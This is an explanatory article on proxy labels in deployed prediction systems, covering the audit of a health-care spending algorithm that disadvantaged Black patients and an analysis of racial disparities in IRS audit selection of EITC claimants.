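# Proxy-Label Failures in Deployed Prediction Systems: Bias, Data Error or Misspecified Objective

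## Targets, labels and proxies in a prediction system

A prediction system is a computer model that estimates something unknown about a person or case from facts already on file. Hospitals use such systems to pick patients for extra care, lenders use them to decide on loans, and judges use them to help decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. Developers build most of these systems from records of past cases with known outcomes, using a program that fits a rule for predicting the outcome from the other facts in each record.

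Often the outcome that people care about is not in the records. Hospital databases have no column for medical need, and courts have no list of every crime committed. Developers instead train the model on a stand-in that the records do hold, such as medical spending or arrests. If the stand-in differs from the outcome, the model can predict the stand-in accurately and still predict the outcome poorly. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point to deployed models with this problem that contributed to unwarranted firings of teachers and to unequal access to medical resources.

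The worry about rewarding a proxy instead of the intended goal is older than machine learning. Its classic statement in management research is Kerr's (1975) *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. In an updated reprint, Kerr (1995) wrote that most organisms find out which activities earn rewards and then do those, often to the near exclusion of everything else. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can then be sensible. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, adapted the title for algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies. These algorithms have only the label to learn from, whereas a worker may also know what the employer hoped for.

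### From goal to decision

Suppose a clinic wants to offer blood tests for diabetes to the patients who would gain most from them. This is its *goal*, which is what the people using the system want to achieve. Gaining from a test is hard to observe, so the clinic chooses a *target*, the quantity it wants a model to predict to help achieve that goal. The obvious target is whether the patient has diabetes.

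Choosing whom to help by predicted risk assumes that the people at highest risk are also the people whom the help would benefit most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the issue using two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what happens to a person who gets the help, and Y(0) is what happens to the same person without it. Nobody observes both. Here X stands for the recorded facts about a person and E for an average. Choosing people by the difference the help makes, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], can give a quite different list from choosing them by their risk without help, E[Y(0) | X].

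The distinction is sometimes harmless. A rain forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because the umbrella keeps its owner dry and doesn't affect the weather. But Liu and colleagues also describe a US programme that required unemployed people to use re-employment services if a model predicted they would stay on benefits for a long time. The predicted duration was in general unrelated to how much the services helped.

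Next the developers need a *label*, the recorded variable they train the model to predict. The clinic has not tested everyone, so its records show only whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. Diagnosis is therefore a *proxy label*, a stand-in for a target that the records lack. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports on a model of this kind, with age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index as inputs.

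Labels tend to come from records an institution already keeps for its own purposes. Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals gather much of their data to support insurance billing. Guerdan and colleagues argue that choosing a label means adopting a measurement model, an assumption about how the label relates to the target, and that developers often leave this assumption unstated. Developers cannot test it in the usual way, by comparing predictions with fresh records, because those records also lack the target.

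The inputs, or *features*, are the facts that the model may use. Training then means choosing the rule that makes a *loss function* as small as possible, the loss being a number that grows as predictions move away from the labels. A common choice is the squared error, (r(X) − L)², where r(X) is the prediction for a person with features X and L is the label, 1 for a diagnosis and 0 for none. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan on fairness in machine learning, gives the standard result. The rule with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional average, which for this label means

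r(x) = E[L | X = x].

For the clinic, E[L | X = x] is the share of patients of a given age, ethnicity and body mass index whom a doctor has diagnosed. The target, diabetes itself, does not appear in the formula. More data and a better algorithm bring the model closer to E[L | X = x], but there is no general reason they should bring it closer to the target.

The prediction for one person is the *score*, R. People usually use scores by setting a *threshold*, t, and acting whenever R > t. Capacity may determine the threshold, as when a clinic with 500 tests offers them to the 500 patients with the highest scores. The clinic may instead set the threshold by weighing missed cases against unneeded tests. If missing a case is 49 times as bad as giving an unneeded test, testing is worthwhile when 49R > 1 − R, or when R exceeds 1/50 (2%). This calculation is correct only if R is the chance that the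 patient has diabetes, rather than the chance of a diagnosis.

Ordinary accuracy checks do not catch the mistake, because they compare the scores on held-back records with the same proxy label used in training. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment proposed by Chouldechova and co-workers, in which developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what worries remain. A model that perfectly predicted doctors' diagnoses would still miss every patient whose diabetes no doctor notices. A more practical check is to train on one proxy and test how well the scores predict several others that experts consider reasonable. If the scores predict those well, that is some evidence for the label, though the proxies may share a flaw.

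### Proxy labels and proxy features

The word "proxy" is also used for inputs, and people often confuse the two uses. A *proxy feature* is an input that stands in for an attribute such as race or sex, as a postcode can for race in a lending model. *Classification* explains why leaving out the attribute may achieve little. Visits to pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female, far too small to identify anyone's sex, but a browsing history contains many such signals, and together they identify it fairly well. A model trained without the attribute can therefore end up equivalent to one trained with it.

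A proxy label stands in for the target on the output side of the system, so inspecting the inputs will not reveal it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a health-care spending algorithm whose developers had left race out of the inputs, and found that the label still produced a racial gap. Adding race to the inputs does not reliably fix the problem either, as the diabetes model shows.

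Extra inputs can worsen a model's predictions when it is trained on a proxy label, though they should not if the label is perfect and data are plentiful. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives conditions under which removing an input from a model trained on a proxy label is guaranteed to improve its predictions of the true outcome.

### Calibration across groups

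Auditors have several tests for whether a system works worse for one group than for another, and a system cannot in general pass all of them at once. Some compare how often each group gets the favourable decision. Others compare the average scores of people who turned out to have the same outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues chose calibration as the test closest to how hospitals use the scores. A score R has *calibration across groups* A and B, for an outcome Y, if

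E[Y | R, group A] = E[Y | R, group B].

At any given score, the average outcome is the same in both groups. It is natural to want this when people with equal scores get equal treatment.

The formula leaves Y open, and nearly everything depends on what goes there. With the label as Y, a well-fitted model tends to do well, because training pushes the score towards the average label. With the target as Y there is no such pressure. Write T for the target and suppose that it has the same scale as the label. Then

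E[T | R, group] = E[L | R, group] + E[T − L | R, group].

Even if the two groups have the same average label at each score, calibration for the target also requires them to have the same average gap between target and label at each score. *Label bias* is a gap that differs systematically between groups. Random noise that averages out in every group would not affect the comparison. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* suggests that label bias has received too little attention, perhaps because researchers often assume that label error is this kind of noise.

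Suppose doctors diagnose 80% of diabetes cases in group A and 50% in group B, and never diagnose the disease wrongly. Suppose also that a model uses each patient's group and estimates the chance of a diagnosis exactly. For patients with a 3% risk of diabetes, the score is 2.4% in group A and 1.5% in group B. With the threshold for a blood test at 2%, only the patients in group A get one. The model is still perfectly calibrated for diagnosis. In each group, doctors have diagnosed 2% of the people with a score of 2%, but 2.5% of those people in group A and 4% in group B have diabetes.

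In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, scores trained on doctors' diagnoses understated the risk of diabetes for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though the model's inputs included race and ethnicity. It is therefore not very informative to say that a model is calibrated across groups without saying for which outcome.

### How a label parts from the goal

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong quantity. For example, a hospital's accounts can record exactly what it spent on a patient without measuring the patient's medical need.

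A label can also measure the right quantity, but less completely in some groups than in others. Diagnosed diabetes has this problem wherever doctors miss a larger share of cases among Hispanic patients than among white patients.

A label may also record what somebody decided instead of what happened. A model fitted to such a *decision label* is trained to imitate earlier decision-makers, including their prejudices. For example, a hiring model fitted to past employment decisions predicts whom employers would choose, not who would do the job well.

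The decision a system is meant to inform can also cause problems with its labels. A *selective label* exists only for cases in which an earlier decision allowed the outcome to be observed. A bank, for example, sees defaults only among the applicants to whom it lent money. In other settings, the outcome is observed for everyone, but the decision has changed it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of child welfare. An investigation can lead to services that reduce the danger to the child, so a model trained on the results without accounting for this effect will screen out families who are likely to benefit.

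Selective labels distort the testing of a model as well as its training. Coston and colleagues cite work on consumer lending in which disparities between groups were notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. An auditor who had only the bank's records of approved loans would therefore underestimate the disparities among all applicants.

One label can have several of these faults. Tools for pretrial release often use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, but re-arrest depends on whom the police choose to arrest, and courts observe it only for defendants they have released. How to classify re-arrest depends partly on how one describes the target. If the target is crime, re-arrest looks like an uneven measurement of the right quantity. Someone who regards an arrest as a police action will call it a decision label or the wrong quantity.

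Guerdan and colleagues classify these problems differently. Their "outcome measurement error" covers any systematic difference between target and proxy, including when the proxy is a manager's review of an employee. They divide the influence of past decisions into intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias (past decisions favoured some kinds of people, so the data over-represent them) and confounding (factors missing from the data drove both the decision and the outcome). Measurement error can arise in any setting, but the other four problems arise only where the decision can affect the outcome.

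### Three readings

Papers that use the term "label bias" differ somewhat on what kind of failure it is. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* classifies it as a type of measurement bias in outcomes. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* places it at the model definition and design stage, where developers use a biased proxy instead of the ideal target.

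On the *bias* reading, the system treats a group unfairly by giving people with equal needs unequal scores along racial or other social lines. Mullainathan and Obermeyer write that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and scale it up.

On the *data error* reading, the records misstate the outcome, so the failure is a measurement problem. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* defines label bias this way, as "measurement error in the dependent variable". Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) accordingly model the measurement process statistically in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*.

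On the *misspecification* reading, the records may be free of errors and the model may do exactly what its developers told it to do, but they told it to pursue the wrong thing. This is a failure of specification, which *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for the Georgetown research centre CSET, defines as conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want from it. Such failures fall under the computer scientist Stuart Russell's broader critique of machines with fixed objectives.

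The same person can hold more than one of these views. In slides for a talk on the spending algorithm, Mullainathan (2021), a co-author of the audit with "racial bias" in its title, named the label as the proximal cause. He wrote that the algorithm had optimised the objective its developers gave it, "but that's not our full objective". He then looked for a deeper cause by asking why anyone had chosen costs and not health, and suggested that people often use the words "utilization" and "health" as if they meant the same thing.

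## The audit of the health-care spending algorithm

Working with a large academic hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label its developers had chosen, and records of what happened to the patients afterwards. Outside auditors of a commercial algorithm can usually see only its results, but this access let the team look for the cause of a racial gap as well as measure it. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis.

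The *Science* article does not name the product. A 2019 PBS report, *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, identified it as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum. The article cites an industry estimate that commercial risk-prediction tools as a class cover 200 million people in the United States each year, though people often attach that figure to this algorithm. PBS put Impact Pro's own reach at 100 million, and the title of an earlier conference version of the study gave 70 million, but none of these figures measures how many people an algorithm harmed.

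### The programme and the data

The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a care management programme. Such programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. They are expensive, so hospitals try to reserve them for the patients who would benefit most.

Each patient received a score during the programme's yearly enrolment period. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information on each patient and a prompt to consider enrolment.

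The sample consisted of primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 whose care fell under risk-based contracts, which give a hospital a financial stake in what its patients cost. It included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as White. Together they contributed about 100,000 patient-years, each of which is one patient's data for one calendar year. All had insurance, 71.2% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older people.

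The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, which listed diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, along with age, sex and type of insurance. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the current year. The auditors compared the scores with each patient's costs and health in that same year, using insurance claims for costs and electronic health records for health. They measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, but also used laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which show how severe some of those conditions were.

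### Equal costs, unequal health

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the auditors calculated that this difference implies a 7.6% difference in mortality, and that the difference of 0.6 percentage points in HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) implies a 30% difference.

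The scores were, however, close to calibrated across groups for cost, with Black patients costing slightly more than White patients at similar scores. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the algorithm only against its own label, cost, would therefore have passed it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer later described this kind of bias as harder to detect than other kinds.

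Comparing average spending would not have revealed the problem either, because Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20. Their spending was only 12% higher, although they had 58% more active conditions.

The auditors compared patients with the same number of conditions and found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Part of this gap arose because the two groups had different illnesses, and it fell to $1,144 when the auditors held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

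A little algebra shows why accurate cost prediction then leads to unequal health at the same score. Write C for cost, H for the number of conditions and R for the score. Suppose that each extra condition adds b dollars to a patient's costs, and that Black patients cost d dollars less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Then

E[C | R, White] = a + b · E[H | R, White]

E[C | R, Black] = a − d + b · E[H | R, Black],

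where a is the cost of a White patient with no conditions. If the score is calibrated for cost, the two left-hand sides are equal. Subtracting one line from the other gives

E[H | R, Black] − E[H | R, White] = d / b.

If b were $3,000 and d were $1,800, Black patients would have 0.6 more conditions than White patients at every score. These round numbers are only illustrative, and real costs do not rise in a straight line. A more accurate cost model would not reduce this gap, because b and d describe how the health system spends money, not how well a model predicts that spending.

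Obermeyer and colleagues drew on earlier research to suggest two broad reasons why less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, but they did not estimate how much each contributed. The first is poverty. Even insured patients may live far from a clinic, lack transport, or be unable to leave a job or a child for an appointment. The second is race itself, through discrimination, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, or patients' distrust of the health system. They cited a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, in which those who saw a Black doctor accepted notably more of the recommended preventive care.

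### Retraining on other labels

To test whether the label caused the gap or was only correlated with it, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same procedure each time and leaving out race. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest.

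The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores. The middle columns give the percentage of all costs or conditions in the test data that these patients accounted for, and the last column gives the percentage of these patients who were Black.

| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
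|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, as expected. The avoidable-cost column is more useful for comparing the other two models, because neither was trained on it. The conditions model predicted avoidable costs almost as well as the total-cost model (18.2% against 18.7%), but the conditions model's top group had nearly twice the share of Black patients. A developer using the usual measures of predictive quality might have seen little reason to prefer one label to another.

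This is good evidence that the label caused most of the difference, because the auditors kept the patients, inputs and procedure the same. It also favours a misspecified objective over bad data as the explanation. As far as anyone has shown, the claims recorded costs correctly, and the model predicted them well. The label counts as an error only if one treats spending as an attempt to measure health, which is not why insurers record it.

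Bias is still a relevant interpretation because the gap between spending and health differed by race. But the cost label was also poor at identifying sick patients in general. Patients in the top group under the cost label had 10.5% of all active conditions, compared with 14.8% for those in the top group under the conditions label. Some of the patients the cost label missed were presumably White patients who were ill but had low health-care costs.

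### Where the 46.5% comes from

The study's most quoted result is that fixing the algorithm would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The auditors replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the racial gap in health at the selection cutoff disappeared.

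The auditors started with the patients above the 97th percentile of the original scores, 17.7% of whom were Black. They then compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally healthy, at which point 46.5% of the selected group was Black.

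The figure is the share of automatically identified patients who are Black. The abstract's wording, "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", is easy to misread as the share of all Black patients who get into the programme, which is much smaller. The top 3% of the sample is roughly 3,000 patient-years, so the simulation would select about 12% of Black patient-years and 2% of White ones. The original scores selected about 4% and 3%.

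The simulation also used the number of conditions patients turned out to have during the year, which a working system would have to predict from the previous year's data. The model trained on chronic conditions is a better guide to what relabelling could achieve at this hospital. Its top group was 26.7% Black. The proper baseline is the retrained cost model's 14.1%, because the commercial algorithm was trained on a different, national dataset.

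The simulation's result may also depend on how it is run. Mullainathan's undated slides, *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, describe the same kind of swap but give a rise from 17.7% to 36.1%, with 28% more chronic illness among Black patients at the threshold. The slides include no explanation of why these figures differ from the published ones. Both versions show a substantial gap, but it would be unwise to treat 46.5% as a precise estimate of how many places Black patients had lost.

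### What doctors did with the scores

In a statement carried by Healthcare Finance News, Optum welcomed the study's "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost" but called the researchers' conclusions misleading. The company said the cost model was only one of many pieces of information for selecting patients. PBS quoted an Optum spokesman as saying that such tools should never replace a doctor's knowledge of a patient's individual needs.

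The hospital's enrolment records allow a partial test of this defence. Only 1.3% of patient-years in the sample involved enrolment in the programme, and Black patients accounted for 19.2% of those. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this share with the share that would have resulted from each of four other ways of filling the same number of places.

| How patients entered the programme | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all active conditions |
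|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that doctors had corrected a small part of the algorithm's bias. This may overstate the correction, because the actual share of Black patients was less than one percentage point above the share from random selection at the same scores, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83).

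The most informative simulation enrolled the sickest patients at each score, while taking the same number from each score band as the real programme. The Black share of those enrolled rose to 26.9%. The hospital's process could therefore have corrected for the algorithm without changing its scores, but it did so only slightly.

The patients actually enrolled accounted for 3.3% of all active conditions, about the same as a random draw of patients with the same scores. The doctors may not be to blame, because enrolment also depended on factors the simulations ignored, such as which clinic a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they changed insurance plans. The score was one input among several, as Optum said, but at this hospital the other inputs did not make up for what the score had missed.

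### The manufacturer's replication

The auditors contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

This is the best evidence that the finding was not peculiar to one hospital, but the number is harder to interpret. It measures a difference between two groups at equal scores, not a count of overlooked illnesses, although PBS reported that the algorithm had "missed nearly 50,000 chronic conditions in black patients". It is also a total across many people, and the article's main text doesn't give the number of Black patients, so a reader cannot work out the gap per person.

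The auditors and the company then tried replacing the label, future cost, with an index that combined a prediction of health with a prediction of cost. They kept the same sample, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. PBS described a new algorithm that used biological data instead of financial data, but cost was still part of the index.

The 84% reduction is impressive given that only the label changed, but it is less surprising because the new label included health and the company's test also measured health. A harder test would have measured whether the patients with the highest new scores had fewer emergencies after joining the programme. The 2019 article reports a trial run on existing records and plans to include improvements in a later version of the product. It does not report that any hospital had used the new label to choose patients.

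### Benefit, need and cost

Health systems cannot observe who would gain most from such a programme, so they assume that the patients with the greatest needs would. Autor (2025), in the MIT economics lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, identifies this as the key assumption because it turns the choice of patients into a pure prediction problem. The algorithm's developers then used cost, which was in the records, to represent need.

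The audit concentrated on the use of cost as a proxy for need. It provides strong evidence that cost understates the needs of Black patients relative to White ones. It provides much less evidence on whether need is a good proxy for benefit, which there are also reasons to doubt. A patient with several advanced diseases may need a great deal of care but gain little from better coordination, while someone with a single badly controlled illness might gain much more. Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to people with severe diabetes, who risk catastrophic complications unless they lower their blood sugar.

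According to the studies that Obermeyer and colleagues reviewed, these programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, but they increase spending on primary care and help at home and do not reduce costs overall. Avoidable cost is therefore a more plausible label than total cost. It still doesn't measure benefit, because a patient may be likely to go to hospital whatever the nurses do.

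The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A count gives a mild condition the same weight as a serious one and, like the diabetes label, leaves out illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. If doctors miss more illness among Black patients, the real gap at the 97th percentile is wider than the recorded 4.8 versus 3.8 conditions. The blood pressure and laboratory results help because they do not depend on a diagnosis, but they exist only for patients who were examined or tested.

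None of this justifies using cost as a label, because a racial gap that appears in the count of conditions, in blood pressure and in several blood tests is unlikely to come from a flaw in any single measure. The same points do limit what one can claim for other labels. The retraining experiment shows that a conditions label would select sicker patients, more of them Black, but it did not test whether those patients would benefit more from the programme.

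### Replications, re-analyses and objections

Independent researchers could not simply rerun the study, because the patient data were confidential. Some looked for the same pattern in other data. Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, used a US government survey that represents the national population outside institutions such as nursing homes. They trained a model on people surveyed in 2014 and 2015 to predict who would be in the top tenth for medical spending, then applied it to a second group surveyed in 2015 and 2016.

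The model placed 10.7% of White people and 6.8% of Black people in its high-spending group. The Black people in that group were sicker, averaging 5.18 major health conditions compared with 4.89 for the White people. They also rated their own physical health as worse and later spent about twice as many nights in hospital. This supports the audit's explanation and shows that the pattern does not depend on one company's software. But the gap in conditions was only 6%, compared with 26% at the hospital. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the model, the threshold and the list of conditions all differed.

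The survey also shows that comparisons between Black and White patients can depend on how health is measured. At the hospital, Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients overall. In the survey, Black people had slightly fewer than White people, 1.8 against 1.97, even though they rated their physical health as worse and had more emergency visits. More of their illnesses may have gone undiagnosed, but the groups may also have differed in age. In a population like this one, a label based on the number of chronic conditions might help Black patients less than it did at the hospital.

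Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy also tried keeping the cost label but giving some training records more weight than others, to offset the link between race and high spending. The new model put 11% of Black people and 9.9% of White people in the high-spending group, while its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on high spenders and on everyone else) fell from just under 73% to a little over 71%. The gap in conditions reversed slightly, but Black people in the group still spent more nights in hospital. Reweighting can therefore change who gets selected without relabelling. The two researchers still thought direct measures of health were obviously preferable, and offered their method for organisations that insist on predicting cost.

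In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) re-analysed the audit to examine whether the programme changed the relationship between cost and health. They used synthetic data released by Obermeyer and colleagues, which imitate the statistical patterns of the real records without describing real patients. They divided patients into high and low groups at the 55th percentile, once by cost and once by number of chronic conditions, and counted the patients who were high on one measure and low on the other.

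Among patients with few conditions, 37% of those outside the programme had high costs, compared with 64% of those enrolled. Among patients with many conditions, 39% of those outside the programme had low costs, compared with 13% of those enrolled. A natural explanation is that the programme itself raises spending, because nurses who watch patients closely arrange more care for them. If so, spending is partly a result of the enrolment decision that the score is supposed to inform.

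Guerdan and colleagues acknowledged three limits to this analysis. The hospital had not enrolled patients at random, so enrollees may have differed from other patients in ways that the data do not show. Chronic conditions are an imperfect standard of comparison. The released data also left out the inputs needed to retrain the algorithm, so the researchers could not measure the effect on its scores.

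Their finding barely weakens the audit's main result, because only 452 of the 48,784 patients in the synthetic data were in the programme, too few to explain a racial gap that appears across the whole range of scores. The finding matters more for predicting how enrolment would affect a patient. Among people outside the programme, well over a third of those with many conditions had low costs, and this group included patients of every race in the data. Cost was therefore a loose proxy for illness even without comparing Black and White patients.

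In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) largely accepted the study, although they rejected several popular complaints about the seven controversial medical algorithms they reviewed. They argued that forcing an algorithm to select every group at the same rate, or to make errors at the same rate, can harm patients of all races. If groups differ in their risk of lung cancer, for example, equal screening rates mean scanning some people who are unlikely to benefit while passing over others who would.

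Coots and colleagues thought the spending algorithm was a different case. The complaint was that healthier White patients were taking places from sicker Black ones, not that Black patients made up too small a share of the programme. They called this label bias and judged it, at least in some circumstances, "both fixable and preventable". Their agreement carries some weight because they were so sceptical of other charges of bias. Still, they want people to judge algorithms by their consequences for patients, and the audit measured how ill people were, not how much the programme helped them.

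Science for the People's *Racism In, Racism Out* argues that the proposed remedy is too narrow, because Obermeyer and colleagues offered technical adjustments while largely ignoring the structural problems behind the bias. This is a little unfair to their article, which discusses poverty, discrimination and distrust as reasons for the difference in spending, though the criticism of the remedy is right. A new label can move sicker Black patients up the list for one programme, but outside that programme it would not change the $1,801 gap in yearly spending between Black and White patients with the same number of conditions.

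## Audits of predictors in taxation, criminal justice, child welfare and hiring

The closest parallel to the hospital's algorithm outside medicine is the US Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) use of automated scores to decide whose tax returns to examine. Courts, child welfare agencies and employers have also used models trained on proxies for what they wanted to know. Researchers have rarely had as much access to those systems, and the evidence about them is weaker.

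### How the IRS selects returns

The IRS audits, or examines, tax returns to find unreported tax and to check that people qualify for the benefits they claim. It audited 0.53% of the individual returns filed for 2014. In recent years about 40% or more of individual audits have concerned returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so if it is larger than the tax owed, the government pays out the difference.

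In 2014 the maximum credit was $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for a worker with three or more. A qualifying child must be related to the claimant in one of several specified ways and live with the claimant for more than half the year.

The IRS conducts nearly all its audits of EITC claimants by mail and usually holds back the refund until the audit ends. If the taxpayer doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the claim. An automated program called the Dependent Database uses rules and risk scores to select about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audits. No examiner reviews its selections, and it doesn't use race as an input.

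*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) draws on anonymised records of about 148 million returns for 2014 and of 780,627 ordinary audits. The research team included an IRS employee and a Treasury employee. The IRS also showed members of the team how it selects returns for audit, although its policy limits what they can publish about this.

The team also had the results of 71,878 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. Ordinary audits produce a selective label, because they reveal errors only on the returns that the IRS chose to examine. The random audits, which check a return almost line by line, show what the IRS would have found if it had chosen other returns.

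### Measuring a racial gap without data on race

The IRS does not collect data on taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate b, the probability that the taxpayer is Black. B is 1 if the taxpayer is Black and 0 otherwise, Y is 1 if the IRS audits the taxpayer and 0 otherwise, and D is the true difference in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers.

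They estimated D in two ways. The probabilistic estimate counts someone with b = 0.7 as 70% of a Black taxpayer and 30% of a non-Black one, then compares the average audit rates of the two groups. The linear estimate fits a straight line to the audit rate as b rises from 0 to 1 and takes its slope. In large samples, these estimates approach

probabilistic estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

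linear estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

The covariance in the first line is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same b. Splitting people between the groups then makes the estimate too low. The covariance in the second line is positive if the IRS audits people with a higher b more often than others of the same race, perhaps because they tend to be poorer. The slope then includes some of the effect of poverty as well as that of race, so the estimate is too high.

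If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The team checked the signs using about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of other taxpayers.

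In the researchers' main calculation, between 70% and 73% of the racial gap in audit rates comes from differences among EITC claimants. The IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. About a fifth of the gap arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC and the IRS audits claimants more often than non-claimants. The split depends on the method, and other reasonable calculations attribute anywhere from 32% to 83% of the gap to differences among claimants.

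Black claimants tended to under-report somewhat more tax than other claimants, but this does not fully explain their higher audit rate. When the researchers grouped claimants by the amount they had under-reported, Black claimants were audited at a higher rate in every group.

### Over-claimed credits and total under-reported tax

Under-reported tax consists of wrongly claimed refundable credits and a remainder that comes largely from undeclared income. Government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who do not qualify for refundable credits, so its label appears to be closer to the amount of wrongly claimed credits than to total under-reported tax.

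Suppose one claimant receives $4,000 too much in credits because he lists a nephew who lives elsewhere. Another hides most of the profits of her building business and owes $20,000 more than she reported, including $3,000 in credits she should not have received. A model that ranks people by excess credits (C) will put the man first, and one that ranks them by total underreported tax (U) will put the builder first. Because the law caps the size of the credits, C is limited in a way that U is not, since U also rises with the amount of income a person hides.

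To see how much this choice matters, Elzayn and colleagues treated the randomly audited EITC returns as the whole population. They ranked these returns in four ways and each time selected the top 1.45%, the real audit rate for EITC claimants. Two rankings used the amounts the random audits had found, which is the Oracle Test carried out with real data. The other two used predictions from models trained on largely the same inputs the IRS has.

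| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average under-reported tax per selected return | Selected returns with under-reported business income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Over-claimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 27.0% |
| Over-claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 31.4% |
| Total under-reported tax, known | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 85.7% |
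| Total under-reported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 83.9% |

Changing the label from over-claimed credits to total under-reporting reverses the racial gap. The rates in the table imply that about 21% of EITC claimants are Black, and that they make up about 43% of the claimants the IRS audits. If the IRS ranked returns by predicted total under-reporting, Black claimants would make up 6% to 7% of those audited. The average selected return would also contain about 70% more under-reported tax than one selected by the model that predicts over-claimed credits.

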